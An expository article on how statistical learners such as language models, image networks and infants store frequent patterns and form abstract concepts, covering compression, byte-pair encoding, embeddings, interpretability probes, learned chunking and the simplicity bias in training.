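# How statistical learners represent frequent patterns and abstract concepts

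## What counts as a frequent pattern and what counts as an abstract concept

A statistical learner is any system, artificial or biological, that adjusts itself to regularities in the data it receives. A language model, for example, learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. An image network can learn by rebuilding pictures from reduced copies. Neither is given a list of patterns to find, but training leaves a record of whatever recurs, such as common letter strings, stock phrases, or neighboring pixels of nearly the same color. A frequent pattern is a particular surface arrangement like these that occurs more often than chance predicts.

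Storing frequent patterns compresses data by shortening its description. This raises the questions of whether such compression is ordinary learning or something lesser that only resembles it, and whether the same process can learn concepts such as "face," whose instances share no fixed arrangement of pixels. Some results suggest that it can learn such concepts, including a face detector that formed in a network trained without labels. How much such a result proves depends on what "pattern," "concept" and "abstract" mean, and the literature uses each word in several ways.

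### Prediction as compression

A formula that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work links prediction to compression. If a model assigns an event probability p, an ideal code built from that model uses −log₂ p bits to encode the event. A certain event takes zero bits, an event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an event with probability 1/8 takes three.

A source prints letters at random, A nine times in ten and B one time in ten. A learner with no experience of the source gives each letter a probability of one half and needs 1,000 bits to encode a thousand letters. A learner with the right frequencies needs 0.15 bits for each A and 3.32 for each B, which averages 0.47 bits per letter, or about 469 bits for the thousand. A learner that overestimates the probability of A at 99 percent needs an average of 0.68 bits per letter, because each B now takes 6.64 bits.

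A model can compress a string more by using the order of its letters than by using their frequencies. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use the example of the string ABABAB. Half its letters are A and half are B, so a model that uses only letter frequencies can't compress it and needs 1,000 bits per thousand letters. A model that looks one letter back and assigns 99 percent probability to the other letter needs about 15.

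The cross-entropy loss, which language-model training reduces, is the average of this same −log p over the text, so lowering the loss shortens the code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this by turning language models into file compressors. It uses arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. The method keeps the slice for the symbol that occurs, divides that slice in the same way, and repeats until the text ends. Any number inside the final slice identifies the whole text, and a wider slice needs fewer binary digits to specify. With the source above, AAB leaves a slice of width 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, which takes about 3.6 bits, the sum of the three symbols' separate code lengths.

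Their largest model, Chinchilla 70B, was trained mostly on text. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with 32.3 percent for the common program gzip. It also beat specialized formats on data unlike its main training data. The paper's results table gives 48.0 percent for image patches, against 58.5 for the image format PNG, and 21.0 percent for speech, against 30.3 for the audio format FLAC. (The abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 for the model.) A small network of 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17 percent but more than doubled the size of the images. Both models were trained on the same kind of objective, so the objective alone does not determine what a learner will be good for.

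Decompressing the file also requires the model, and counting Chinchilla's parameters brings the total to about 140 times the size of the original gigabyte. Queloz and Beckmann write the total description length as L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data given the model. The training loss measures only the second term. Under the full measure, a pattern is worth including in the model only if it recurs often enough to save at least as many bits as it takes to describe.

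Compressing and learning to predict are the same at the level of the objective, but not every way of shortening a record helps predict what comes next. Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalog of planetary positions. A stenographer could abbreviate every recurring term, whereas Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. Both versions are shorter, but only Kepler's lets you predict where Venus will be in the following days. A learner that stores common strings compresses as the stenographer does, and code length alone does not show whether it has also found anything like Kepler's laws.

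### Looking inside a network

To find out, researchers have to examine the learner's internals. An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss. For any one input, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of units.

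A feature is a direction or pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input. Researchers also use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single units, to directions, and to components of larger subnetworks. Treating single units as features is awkward because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis and cite work in which units responded to several things even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

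Three tools recur in the experiments. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that a probe is separate from the network and doesn't change it. If the probe predicts the property successfully, the activations contain information about that property.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder's middle layer is much wider than the layer under study, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer. Training lets only a few entries in the middle layer be active at a time, so each input is represented by a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or dictionary feature, has its own direction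 and a strength that depends on the input.

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see which abilities the network loses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates a sparse autoencoder feature by multiplying the feature's strength by its direction, subtracting the product from the network's activity, and then running the rest of the computation. The experiment also ablates an equal number of randomly chosen features for comparison, because almost any damage has some effect.

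### Occurring together and replacing each other

The letters t, h and e occur together. The words "cat" and "dog" are related mostly because they fit the same gaps, such as "She fed the ___" and "the ___ slept." A statistical learner could pick up both regularities from raw text, but it would need to track which items occur together for the first and which items share contexts for the second.

Linguists call the two relations syntagmatic and paradigmatic. *The Corpus Replication Task* (2018) illustrates the syntagmatic kind with "hermetically sealed," whose first word rarely appears without its second, and the paradigmatic kind with "apple" and "pear," which appear in similar contexts. Counting how often words appear side by side is enough to detect syntagmatic pairs, but it can miss paradigmatic pairs completely. "Father" and "dad" seldom appear together, as *Semantic Similarity from Natural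 Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) observes, but they appear with the same other words, so detecting their relation requires comparing those neighboring words.

A chunk is a frequent pattern that a learner stores and reuses as one unit. A category is a set of different patterns that the learner treats alike because they play the same role in context. "The" is a chunk, and the nouns that can follow "she fed the" form a category. Categories can shorten a code too. Suppose twenty nouns all fit the same fifty sentence frames. Listing every pairing takes a thousand entries, while listing the nouns and frames separately takes seventy. The shorter list also covers pairings that never appeared in training.

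Most language models get some of their chunks from a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the model sees it. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds these pieces by merging adjacent symbols that often occur together. Ready-made chunks can help a network that is too small to learn many itself, but a larger network may do better with raw characters. Delétang and colleagues tested this on networks of several sizes. For the smallest, with 200,000 parameters, going from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 chunks improved compression from 22.9 to 19.3 percent. For one with 38 million parameters, the same change worsened compression from 6.4 to 9.0 percent, which they attribute to the difficulty of choosing among more symbols at each step.

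### Two senses of "abstract"

"Animal" is more abstract than "beagle" in the sense that it covers more things and conveys less about each. A representation can also be abstract in the sense that it is far removed from the surface form of the input. If the same internal activity appears for a photograph of a person and for that person's written name, that activity cannot be tracking pixels or letters, because the two inputs have none in common.

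Psychologists draw a similar distinction. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, separates a word's specificity, its place in a hierarchy from broad to narrow, from its concreteness, its tie to perceptual experience. The two vary independently. "Black oak" is more specific than "tree" though both are concrete, and "ponder" is more specific than "think" though both are abstract. According to *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, cognitive scientists usually use "abstraction" to mean detachment from perception, while computer scientists tend to use it to mean inclusiveness.

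Remoteness from the surface is similar to Bolognesi's low concreteness, but not identical. A particular person is completely concrete and specific, yet a representation of that person is remote from the surface if it stays the same when the input changes from a photograph to a name. Conversely, a network could sort pictures into categories as broad as animals and plants using a surface property, how green the pictures are.

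An abstract concept is a category whose representation stays the same across large changes in surface form and which does not reduce to one pattern or a simple correlation. It need not be coarse. Barez and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a concept is any distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, so a chunk would qualify.

### Four tests

The most direct test of whether a representation is abstract is whether it stays the same when everything except the concept varies. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with an abstraction score. Their toy example has squares and circles, each in red and in blue. Subtracting the network's average activity for red circles from its average for red squares gives a "shape" direction, and the blue items give another. The score is the cosine of the angle between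 the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a deep image network that they trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, the score did not rise steadily and leveled off well below 1, so the representation was only partly invariant.

A stable representation can still track a simple feature rather than an abstract concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines researchers who look for the concept "basketball" using pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction they find may represent "orange" instead. To show that a representation is irreducible to simple statistics, researchers must rule out such alternatives. These include low-order statistics for images (averages and pairwise correlations, such as overall color) and n-gram frequencies for text (counts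 of runs of n consecutive tokens). The test can only rule out the alternatives researchers try, so a simple statistic they haven't tried could still explain the representation.

A representation transfers to new formats if something learned on one surface works on another without retraining. Yang and colleagues train a shape probe on red items and test it on blue ones. They show that, under mild assumptions, the probe's error rate on the blue items is about Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ), where α is the abstraction score, ‖u‖ the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ the spread of the blue items along the probe's direction, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In this setting, greater invariance therefore improves transfer. If the distance is four times the spread, a score of 1 gives about 2 percent errors, a score of 0.5 gives 16 percent, and a score of 0 gives 50 percent,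 which is chance.

None of this shows that the network uses the concept. Freiesleben makes causal use part of the definition of representation. On this definition, a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize. Researchers usually test for causal use by ablation, which means disabling a component. In a language model, later components can partly make up for the disabled one, so a small effect may understate what it was doing. A large effect shows that the component matters but doesn't show what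 it computes.

These tests can give different results. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested four language models on seven relations, such as "opposite of," in open-ended English, in another language (French or Spanish), and as multiple choice. They then ranked the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, by two measures. The first was how similar a head's outputs were for the same relation across formats. The second was how well copying a head's output from an intact prompt into a scrambled one restored the right answer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two rankings had no heads in common in their top twenty and six in their top hundred.

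The invariant heads did affect the model's output, though. Opiełka and colleagues gave the same model a prompt that mixed English opposites with French translations and ended on "salty." Adding the summed output of the top invariant heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever prompt format that output came from. Adding the causal heads' output raised it by 56 points when that output came from open-ended English prompts. Causal-head output from French prompts instead made pieces of French words more likely, and output from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. With no examples in the prompt, the invariant heads had almost no effect, so they could only strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrated.

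## How learners store strings and correlations that recur

Byte-pair encoding is simple enough to work by hand. Each step replaces every copy of the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols with one new symbol. For example, "the cat the hat the mat" has 23 characters, including spaces. Four pairs are tied at three copies each: t-h, h-e, a-t, and e followed by a space. If ties go to the leftmost pair, the merges are as follows, with ␣ for a space.

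| Merge | New symbol | Copies replaced | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | th | 3 | 20 |
| th + e | the | 3 | 17 |
| the + ␣ | the␣ | 3 | 14 |
| a + t | at | 3 | 11 |
| at + ␣ | at␣ | 2 | 9 |
| at␣ + the␣ | at␣the␣ | 2 | 7 |

No pair now occurs twice, so another merge would not shorten the text. The first three merges build "the" with its space attached, which is a sensible chunk. The last builds "at the ", which recurs only because the three nouns rhyme. Real tokenizers mostly avoid such chunks by splitting text at word boundaries before merging starts.

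The table doesn't count the symbols needed to define the new symbols, which belong to the L(M) term of the total description length. Storing a chunk of length k that occurs n times saves k − 1 symbols per copy, or n(k − 1) in all. Its dictionary entry takes about k + 1 symbols, k to spell the chunk and one to name it. The chunk therefore shortens the total description when n(k − 1) exceeds about k + 1. Storing "the " saves 9 symbols and adds 5, so the total falls from 23 to 19. Storing "at" saves 3 and adds 3, so the total stays the same. A two-letter chunk must occur at least four times to shorten the description, and a four-letter chunk at least twice.

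Byte-pair encoding doesn't make this calculation, but stops after a number of merges that the user sets in advance. Running all six merges above gives 7 symbols of text. The dictionary takes another 18, because each merge is entered as a new symbol plus its two parts, so the total is longer than the original. The rule of thumb is rough because it counts symbols instead of bits, and a larger set of symbols usually takes more bits per symbol to tell apart.

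Always merging the most frequent pair can also go wrong, because a merge can use up letters that a better merge needs. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy Byte-Pair Encoding Achieves 0.391 of the Optimum*, give an example with equal numbers of six separate blocks, xabz, xa, bz, pabq, pa and bq. With 100 of each block and a budget of five merges, merging xa, bz, pa and bq and then joining xa to bz removes 900 symbols. But ab ties with the first four pairs at 200 copies each, so the rule may pick it first. That merge removes 200 symbols and leaves no pair with more than 100 copies, so the five merges remove only 600.

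Kozma and Voderholzer showed in *Theoretical Analysis of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2024) that no efficient algorithm can find merges that come arbitrarily close to the best possible shortening on every input, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Baliga and colleagues prove that the greedy method always achieves at least 39.1 percent of the best possible shortening, though on some specially built inputs it achieves only about 43 percent. A token vocabulary is thus a list of pairs that were frequent when they were merged, and the description of the text it produces may be noticeably longer than the shortest one.

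Lempel-Ziv coding, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977, needs no separate dictionary. It replaces a repeated string with an instruction to go back some distance in the text and copy some number of characters. The example phrase becomes "the cat ", "back 8, copy 4" (for "the "), "h", "back 8, copy 7" (for "at the "), "m", and "back 8, copy 2" (for "at"), for a total of ten plain characters and three copy instructions. The gzip program in Delétang and colleagues' comparison uses this scheme and also gives shorter codes to more common symbols.

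Byte-pair encoding gives each chunk a permanent name, whereas Lempel-Ziv coding only points to an earlier passage. Both methods need exact repeats. If the statistics of the source never change and the coder can look back without limit, Lempel-Ziv coding still approaches the shortest code length per symbol that any method could reach. This happens because longer and longer stretches eventually recur word for word. But the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so long stretches can take too long to recur, and most sensible sentences never appear twice.

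### Correlated pixels and co-occurring words

Neighboring pixels rarely repeat exactly, but they do vary together, and a learner can store that too. One way is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Let a unit have inputs x and weights w, with output y = w·x. The plain rule adds ηyx to the weights, where η is a small learning rate, and the weights then grow without limit. In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that shrinks them as the output grows:

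Δw = ηy(x − yw)

Suppose the inputs average zero, and let C be their covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Over many inputs, the average change in w is η(Cw − (wᵀCw)w). For nonzero weights, this is zero only when Cw is a multiple of w and w has length 1. The directions that satisfy this condition are the principal components of the data. The rule converges to the one along which the data vary most, because small deviations from any of the others grow.

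For example, suppose two neighboring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the unit starts with weights (1, 0), it responds only to the first pixel. Cw is then (1, 0.9), and subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.9), so the second weight rises. The weights stop changing at about (0.71, 0.71), where the unit responds to the brightness that the pixels share. That direction carries 1.9 of the total variance of 2, or 95 percent.

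A linear autoencoder, whose units only multiply and add, reaches the same result by learning to rebuild its input from a narrow middle layer with as little squared error as possible. With one middle unit and the same two pixels, the best solution transmits the shared brightness and drops the difference, leaving an average squared error of 0.1 out of 2. With m middle units, the best solution keeps the m leading principal components, though each unit may carry a mixture of them. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved this in 1989, and also showed that the error has no worse local minimum where training could get stuck.

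Oja's rule uses only the activity at a unit's own connections, while the autoencoder uses a reconstruction error for the whole input. They reach the same answer because the covariance matrix determines both. The correlation also allows a shorter code. If the brightnesses follow a bell curve, a coder that uses the correlation saves −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.2 bits per pair of pixels, over coding each pixel separately. But a covariance matrix describes only pairwise relations, and learning edge detectors from photographs requires something more, such as sparse coding's limit on how many units are active at once.

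Word embeddings apply similar mathematics to text. An embedding is a list of perhaps 300 numbers that stands for a word. The program word2vec, from 2013, learns two such lists per word, one for the word itself and one for its appearances as a neighbor. In its best-known version, training raises the dot product of the two lists for each pair of words that occur near each other, and lowers it for r randomly drawn pairs. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 where these two pressures balance:

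w·c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log r

The first term compares how often word w and neighbor c occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a corpus has a million neighboring pairs, of which 1,000 involve "cat" and 100 involve "purred." The two words would occur together 0.1 times by chance. If they actually occur together 20 times, the ratio is 200 and its natural logarithm is 5.3. With five random pairs for each real one, the dot product should be about 3.7.

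For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the full table of these targets has 2.5 billion cells, but the two sets of vectors contain only 30 million numbers. Training can therefore only approximate the table, using the product of two much thinner tables. This is factorization, and keeping the leading principal components of a data table is another example. A useful side effect is that words with similar rows in the table get similar vectors, so "father" and "dad" end up close together even if they never appear in the same sentence.

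### Infants and nonsense words

Babies also pick up sequence statistics. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a child has to find the boundaries some other way. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether the order of the syllables is enough. They played 24 infants two minutes of monotone synthetic speech with no pauses or stress, made of four three-syllable nonsense words in random order: "bidakupadotigolabubidaku..."

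The only cue was transitional probability, the frequency of the pair XY divided by the frequency of X. Within a word it was 1, since "bi" was always followed by "da." Across a boundary it was one third, because any of the other three words could come next. To encode the speech, a listener who knew these probabilities would need 1.6 bits for the first syllable of each word and none for the other two.

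The researchers then repeated single three-syllable strings through a loudspeaker beside a blinking light, and timed how long each infant kept looking toward it. The infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in an unfamiliar order. A second group of 24 infants had a harder test, which compared words with "part-words" made from the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. The infants had heard these part-words in the stream too. They listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to part-words. Both differences were under a second but statistically significant.

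Part-words had also been rarer than words, so the infants might just have tracked how often each string occurred. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, controlled for frequency in a new stream and attributed the infants' success to transitional probability. In a later review, *Statistical learning*, Aslin and Saffran (2025) say that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs, and describe similar learning for tones and visual shapes, and in other species.

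Tracking a statistic is different from storing a chunk. *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* reports that newborns track these probabilities but retain only the first syllable of each word. The 1996 listening times alone don't show whether an eight-month-old has stored "bidaku" as a unit or has only learned which transitions to expect.

### Word-sized units inside language models

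Researchers can look inside an artificial network for the chunks it has learned. Language models are a good test case because their tokenizers often split words into pieces that don't reflect their meaning. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern. None of these pieces has a relevant meaning, so if the model treats the word as a unit, it must have learned to combine them after tokenization.

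In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on every layer to predict the current token, the next one, and each of the three before it. For most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens well into the network. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars," their accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. The same drop appeared for multi-token words in a test on 500 Wikipedia articles. Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

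They then used erasure to list the model's hidden vocabulary. A string of tokens scores higher if the probes get worse at identifying the tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, and lower if they get worse at identifying tokens outside it. On the Wikipedia articles, this method recovered about 1,800 strings from Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9 percent were multi-token words or named entities. It recovered about 900 from Llama-3-8b, but only 5 percent were multi-token words or named entities. Llama-3's tokenizer has four times as many entries, so it splits fewer words into multiple tokens, and a larger share of its list was phrases ("gold medalists") and bits of code.

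This early method found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words present, and there is no ground truth for which strings a model treats as units. On a different set of documents, one of the top-scoring strings from Llama-2-7b was a row of 72 equals signs, a frequent pattern with no meaning. The evidence for erasure also depends on what probes can read, and Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the model needs the merged representation.

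### Networks that place their own boundaries

A newer design drops the tokenizer and has the network learn where to cut. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, call it H-Net. It reads raw bytes, which in English text means roughly one per letter. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector, and a routing module compares the vector with the one before it:

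p = ½(1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between learned projections of the two vectors. The score is near 0 when neighboring vectors are similar and near 1 when they are opposed. The network starts a new chunk when the score is 0.5 or above. Only the vectors at these boundaries form the shorter sequence that goes on to the main network, which holds most of the parameters. A decoder then spreads the main network's output back over the bytes and predicts the next byte.

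A yes-or-no decision about where to cut is hard to train because a small change in the score usually leaves the decision unchanged. H-Net therefore blends each low-confidence chunk with the ones before it, so that small changes in the score affect the loss. The designers added a second loss that pulls the average chunk length toward a target. They explain that without it, the network may keep nearly every byte or discard too many.

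Hwang and colleagues compared models that used equal amounts of data and computation. With a target of six bytes per chunk, a network of 680 million parameters settled at 4.8, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's byte-pair tokenizer, and put most of its boundaries at spaces. It encoded unseen text at 0.755 bits per byte, compared with 0.756 for a standard model with the byte-pair tokenizer and 0.780 for an H-Net that cut the text every six bytes. Adding a second round of chunking lowered the network's figure to 0.743 and produced larger chunks, such as "the backbone" and "such as." On Chinese, which is written without spaces, a bigger two-round version used 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.740 for the tokenized model.

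Later measurements only partly support the idea that the network has discovered words. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) checked in *SOMBRERO* whether H-Net's chunks start where text is hard to predict, as the infants' nonsense words did. They divided the average code length of the next byte at chunk starts by the average over all positions, so a score of 1 means no relation. An H-Net with about a billion parameters scored 1.19, and one with 2.19 billion scored 2.0. Their own variant, with an extra loss that steers boundaries toward unpredictable bytes, scored 3.1 at the larger size, but the two larger networks compressed text equally well, at 0.613 bits per byte.

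Quite different ways of splitting a string can give the same code length. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net that splits "checking" after "ch" and breaks "model" into three. Good compression favors chunks of some sort, but they need not match the ones in a dictionary.

### Recurring states of a whole network

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, looked for chunks in a network's activity rather than in the text, where the experiments so far had looked. They propose the reflection hypothesis, that a trained network's activity mirrors the regularities of its data. They first tested it on a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The network had only 12 hidden units and learned to predict the next letter in sequences where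 ABCD appeared among runs of E.

To find recurring states, they sorted each unit's activity into a few numbered levels and wrote each state as a string of 12 digits. They then merged strings that often followed each other, which is essentially byte-pair encoding applied to the network's activity. In a sample of the resulting table, A, B, C and D had one state each, while E had about a dozen, presumably because an E can come at different points in a run. On test data, looking up the state in the table always identified the current letter.

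That alone proves little. A network's state depends on its recent inputs, so recurring inputs will tend to produce recurring states even before any training. Two further results say more. When Wu and colleagues swapped in the state that belonged to a different letter, the network's prediction changed accordingly, so the states do play a part in the computation. And when the vocabulary was CDAB, AB and ABCD, where what follows CD depends on the word it is in, trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones. (They concede that the number of chunks they count may partly reflect how they grouped the activity levels.)

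For language models, they averaged a layer's activity over every occurrence of a chosen word, kept the units that stayed close to their average, and checked whether this pattern detected the word in new text. It did for "cheese," "cake" and "cheesecake" in Llama-3-8B. They extended the test to the 100 most frequent English words and to three smaller models with different architectures (T5, RWKV and Mamba). Forcing the "cheese" pattern onto Llama-3 steered its text toward cheese, and setting those units to zero could make it avoid the word. Because the researchers chose the words beforehand, the results show that each word has a stable pattern, but not whether the model's activity naturally divides into patterns that match words.

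Their small networks stored pieces of words but did not reuse them without help. After learning the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, a network did poorly on the new word ABCDLMN, although its training had included both halves. It learned the new word better when the researchers inserted, after each D, the state that normally comes before L.

### Whether this is ordinary learning

The training objective rewards storing whatever recurs. Suppose e follows "th" 60 percent of the time in some text, and a network that has learned only letter frequencies gives it a probability of 12 percent. The loss on each such e is 3.1 bits, but it would be 0.7 if the network predicted 60 percent. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities, and the average slope of the loss with respect to the score for e in this context is the predicted probability minus the actual frequency, 0.12 − 0.60 = −0.48. Because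 the slope is negative, training raises the score, and the slope reaches zero only when the prediction matches the frequency. The same arithmetic applies after "northeaster" or "break a le", so a network trained this way learns to predict the rest of a familiar string with near certainty, even though nothing in the arithmetic refers to chunks.

Llama has no component for assembling words, and the 12-unit network was trained only to predict the next letter. H-Net does have special components, but they are there to save computation by making the boundaries explicit.

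A learner may still need built-in assumptions. Aslin and Saffran point out that any input has infinitely many statistics a learner could track, so something must narrow the search. For infants, they suggest evolved biases and earlier learning. In an artificial network, the architecture helps narrow the search. When Hwang and colleagues changed the type of layer in H-Net's encoder and decoder but kept the same objective, both compression and prediction got much worse.

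A store of chunks doesn't record that two chunks mean the same thing. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two pieces and "hawaii" into four, and nothing in its table of merges connects them. The table doesn't connect "sofa" and "couch" either. If someone replaced every "couch" in a corpus with a made-up five-letter string, byte-pair and Lempel-Ziv coding would compress the corpus about as well as before, because they use only the fact that the string recurs. Embeddings capture more, because they place words that appear in similar contexts close together. But "hot" and "cold" also appear in similar contexts, so closeness isn't the same as shared meaning, and the vectors alone don't determine where one category ends and the next begins.

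## Which regularities are learned first, and how often they must occur

Very early in training, a language model often generates one common word, such as "the," over and over, as Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) mention in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. Such a model has learned which words are common but not which words follow which. Image networks also usually learn low-order statistics before regularities that involve many variables at once.

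Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt named this tendency the distributional simplicity bias in 2023. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), they conjectured that a classifier first tells classes apart by their averages, then also by how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later by statistics of three or more inputs. The order of a statistic is the number of variables it combines, so an average is first-order and a covariance is second-order.

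### Why low-order statistics come first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. It uses a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point from the function's derivatives at that point. Let L(x) be the network's loss on an input x, and let μ be the average input. If the input is a single pixel, averaging the series over the data gives

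E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½L″(μ)E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙L‴(μ)E[(x − μ)³] + …

where E stands for the average. There is no first-derivative term because deviations from an average cancel out. The three terms shown depend on the data through the mean, the variance and the skewness (how lopsided the values are). With many pixels, the second-order terms contain the covariance of every pair, and the third-order terms contain a similar quantity for every three.

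Higher-order terms tend to start out small. A pixel with values between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.5 can't deviate from that average by more than 0.5. If all the derivatives equaled 1, the second-order term could be at most 0.125, the third-order term 0.021 and the fourth-order term 0.0026. An image contains far more triples of pixels than pairs, but Belrose and colleagues argue that the shrinking moments roughly offset this growth in number, so the increasing divisors (2, 6, 24 and so on) still make the higher-order terms smaller. Early in training, gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss most through the low-order terms. The higher-order terms can grow as training adapts the derivatives to the data.

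This argument makes the bias plausible but doesn't prove it. It depends on an untrained network having reasonably well-behaved derivatives, and we can infer little from it about how long each stage should last.

### Images with altered statistics

If a classifier relies only on averages and covariances, giving a dog picture the averages and covariances of goldfish pictures should make it answer "goldfish." Belrose and colleagues tested this by grafting one class's statistics onto another's images with the smallest possible change. For a single pixel, the change from class A to class B is

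x → μ_B + (σ_B/σ_A)(x − μ_A)

where σ is the standard deviation. The full version does the same with covariance matrices. They also used a milder edit that changes each pixel's distribution separately. In their example of that edit, the dog's fur turns reddish and the grass darkens slightly, but anyone can still see a dog.

Researchers trained several kinds of image network on ordinary pictures for 65,536 steps and, during training, tested them on pictures edited to have some of the statistics of another class. One dataset was CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes. A network that ignored the edit would choose the other class well under 10 percent of the time, because it would confidently choose the original one. Every network chose the other class more than 10 percent of the time at some point. One type, ConvNeXt, peaked at over 40 percent after 1,024 steps, on images with both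 averages and covariances altered.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept only the low-order statistics by drawing images from a maximum-entropy distribution, the least structured one that fits a given set of statistics. If the statistics are averages and covariances, and pixels can take any value, this is the multidimensional bell curve. The CIFAR-10 "airplanes" and "frogs" drawn this way look nothing like airplanes or frogs, yet networks early in training classified many of them correctly. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the distribution of each separate pixel than on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, some networks early in training did better on the separate-pixel images than on real ones.

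The networks later lost much of this ability, and accuracy on the artificial images often fell below chance. It hardly fell on handwritten digits, probably because averages and covariances are enough to produce recognizable digits. For photographs, the early successes show that a network can identify a class such as frogs by something close to its mix of colors, before it has anything like a concept of a frog.

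Networks trained without class labels learn in the same order. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) studies networks that learn to remove noise from images. These networks began to do better on real images than on bell-curve imitations with the same covariances only after about 1,000 training steps. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) splits images into waves. For image patches whose statistics are the same everywhere, the waves' amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, while their phases (the positions of the crests) carry the higher-order information. Networks learned to use the amplitudes first. Edges depend on the phases because many waves must line up in one place to form an edge.

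### The same order in text

Text has no brightness to average, but n-gram frequencies can take the place of averages and covariances. Suppose each position in a text has a list of zeros with a single 1, in the entry for the token at that position. This is a one-hot encoding. Let x₁,the be 1 if the first token is "the" and 0 otherwise, and let x₂,cat be 1 if the second token is "cat." Their product is 1 only when the text starts with "the cat," so

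E[x₁,the · x₂,cat] = P(the text starts with "the cat")

A moment is an average of products like this one. Repeating a factor changes nothing, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. A product that requires two different tokens at the same position is always 0. Belrose and colleagues prove that, if n-grams may contain gaps ("the __ dog"), every moment of the one-hot sequence is an n-gram frequency, and vice versa. A language model multiplies the one-hot lists by a fixed table to get its embeddings, so two bodies of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to length k have the same embedding moments up to order k. The simplicity bias implies that a model should learn the frequencies of single tokens first, then of pairs, then of longer runs.

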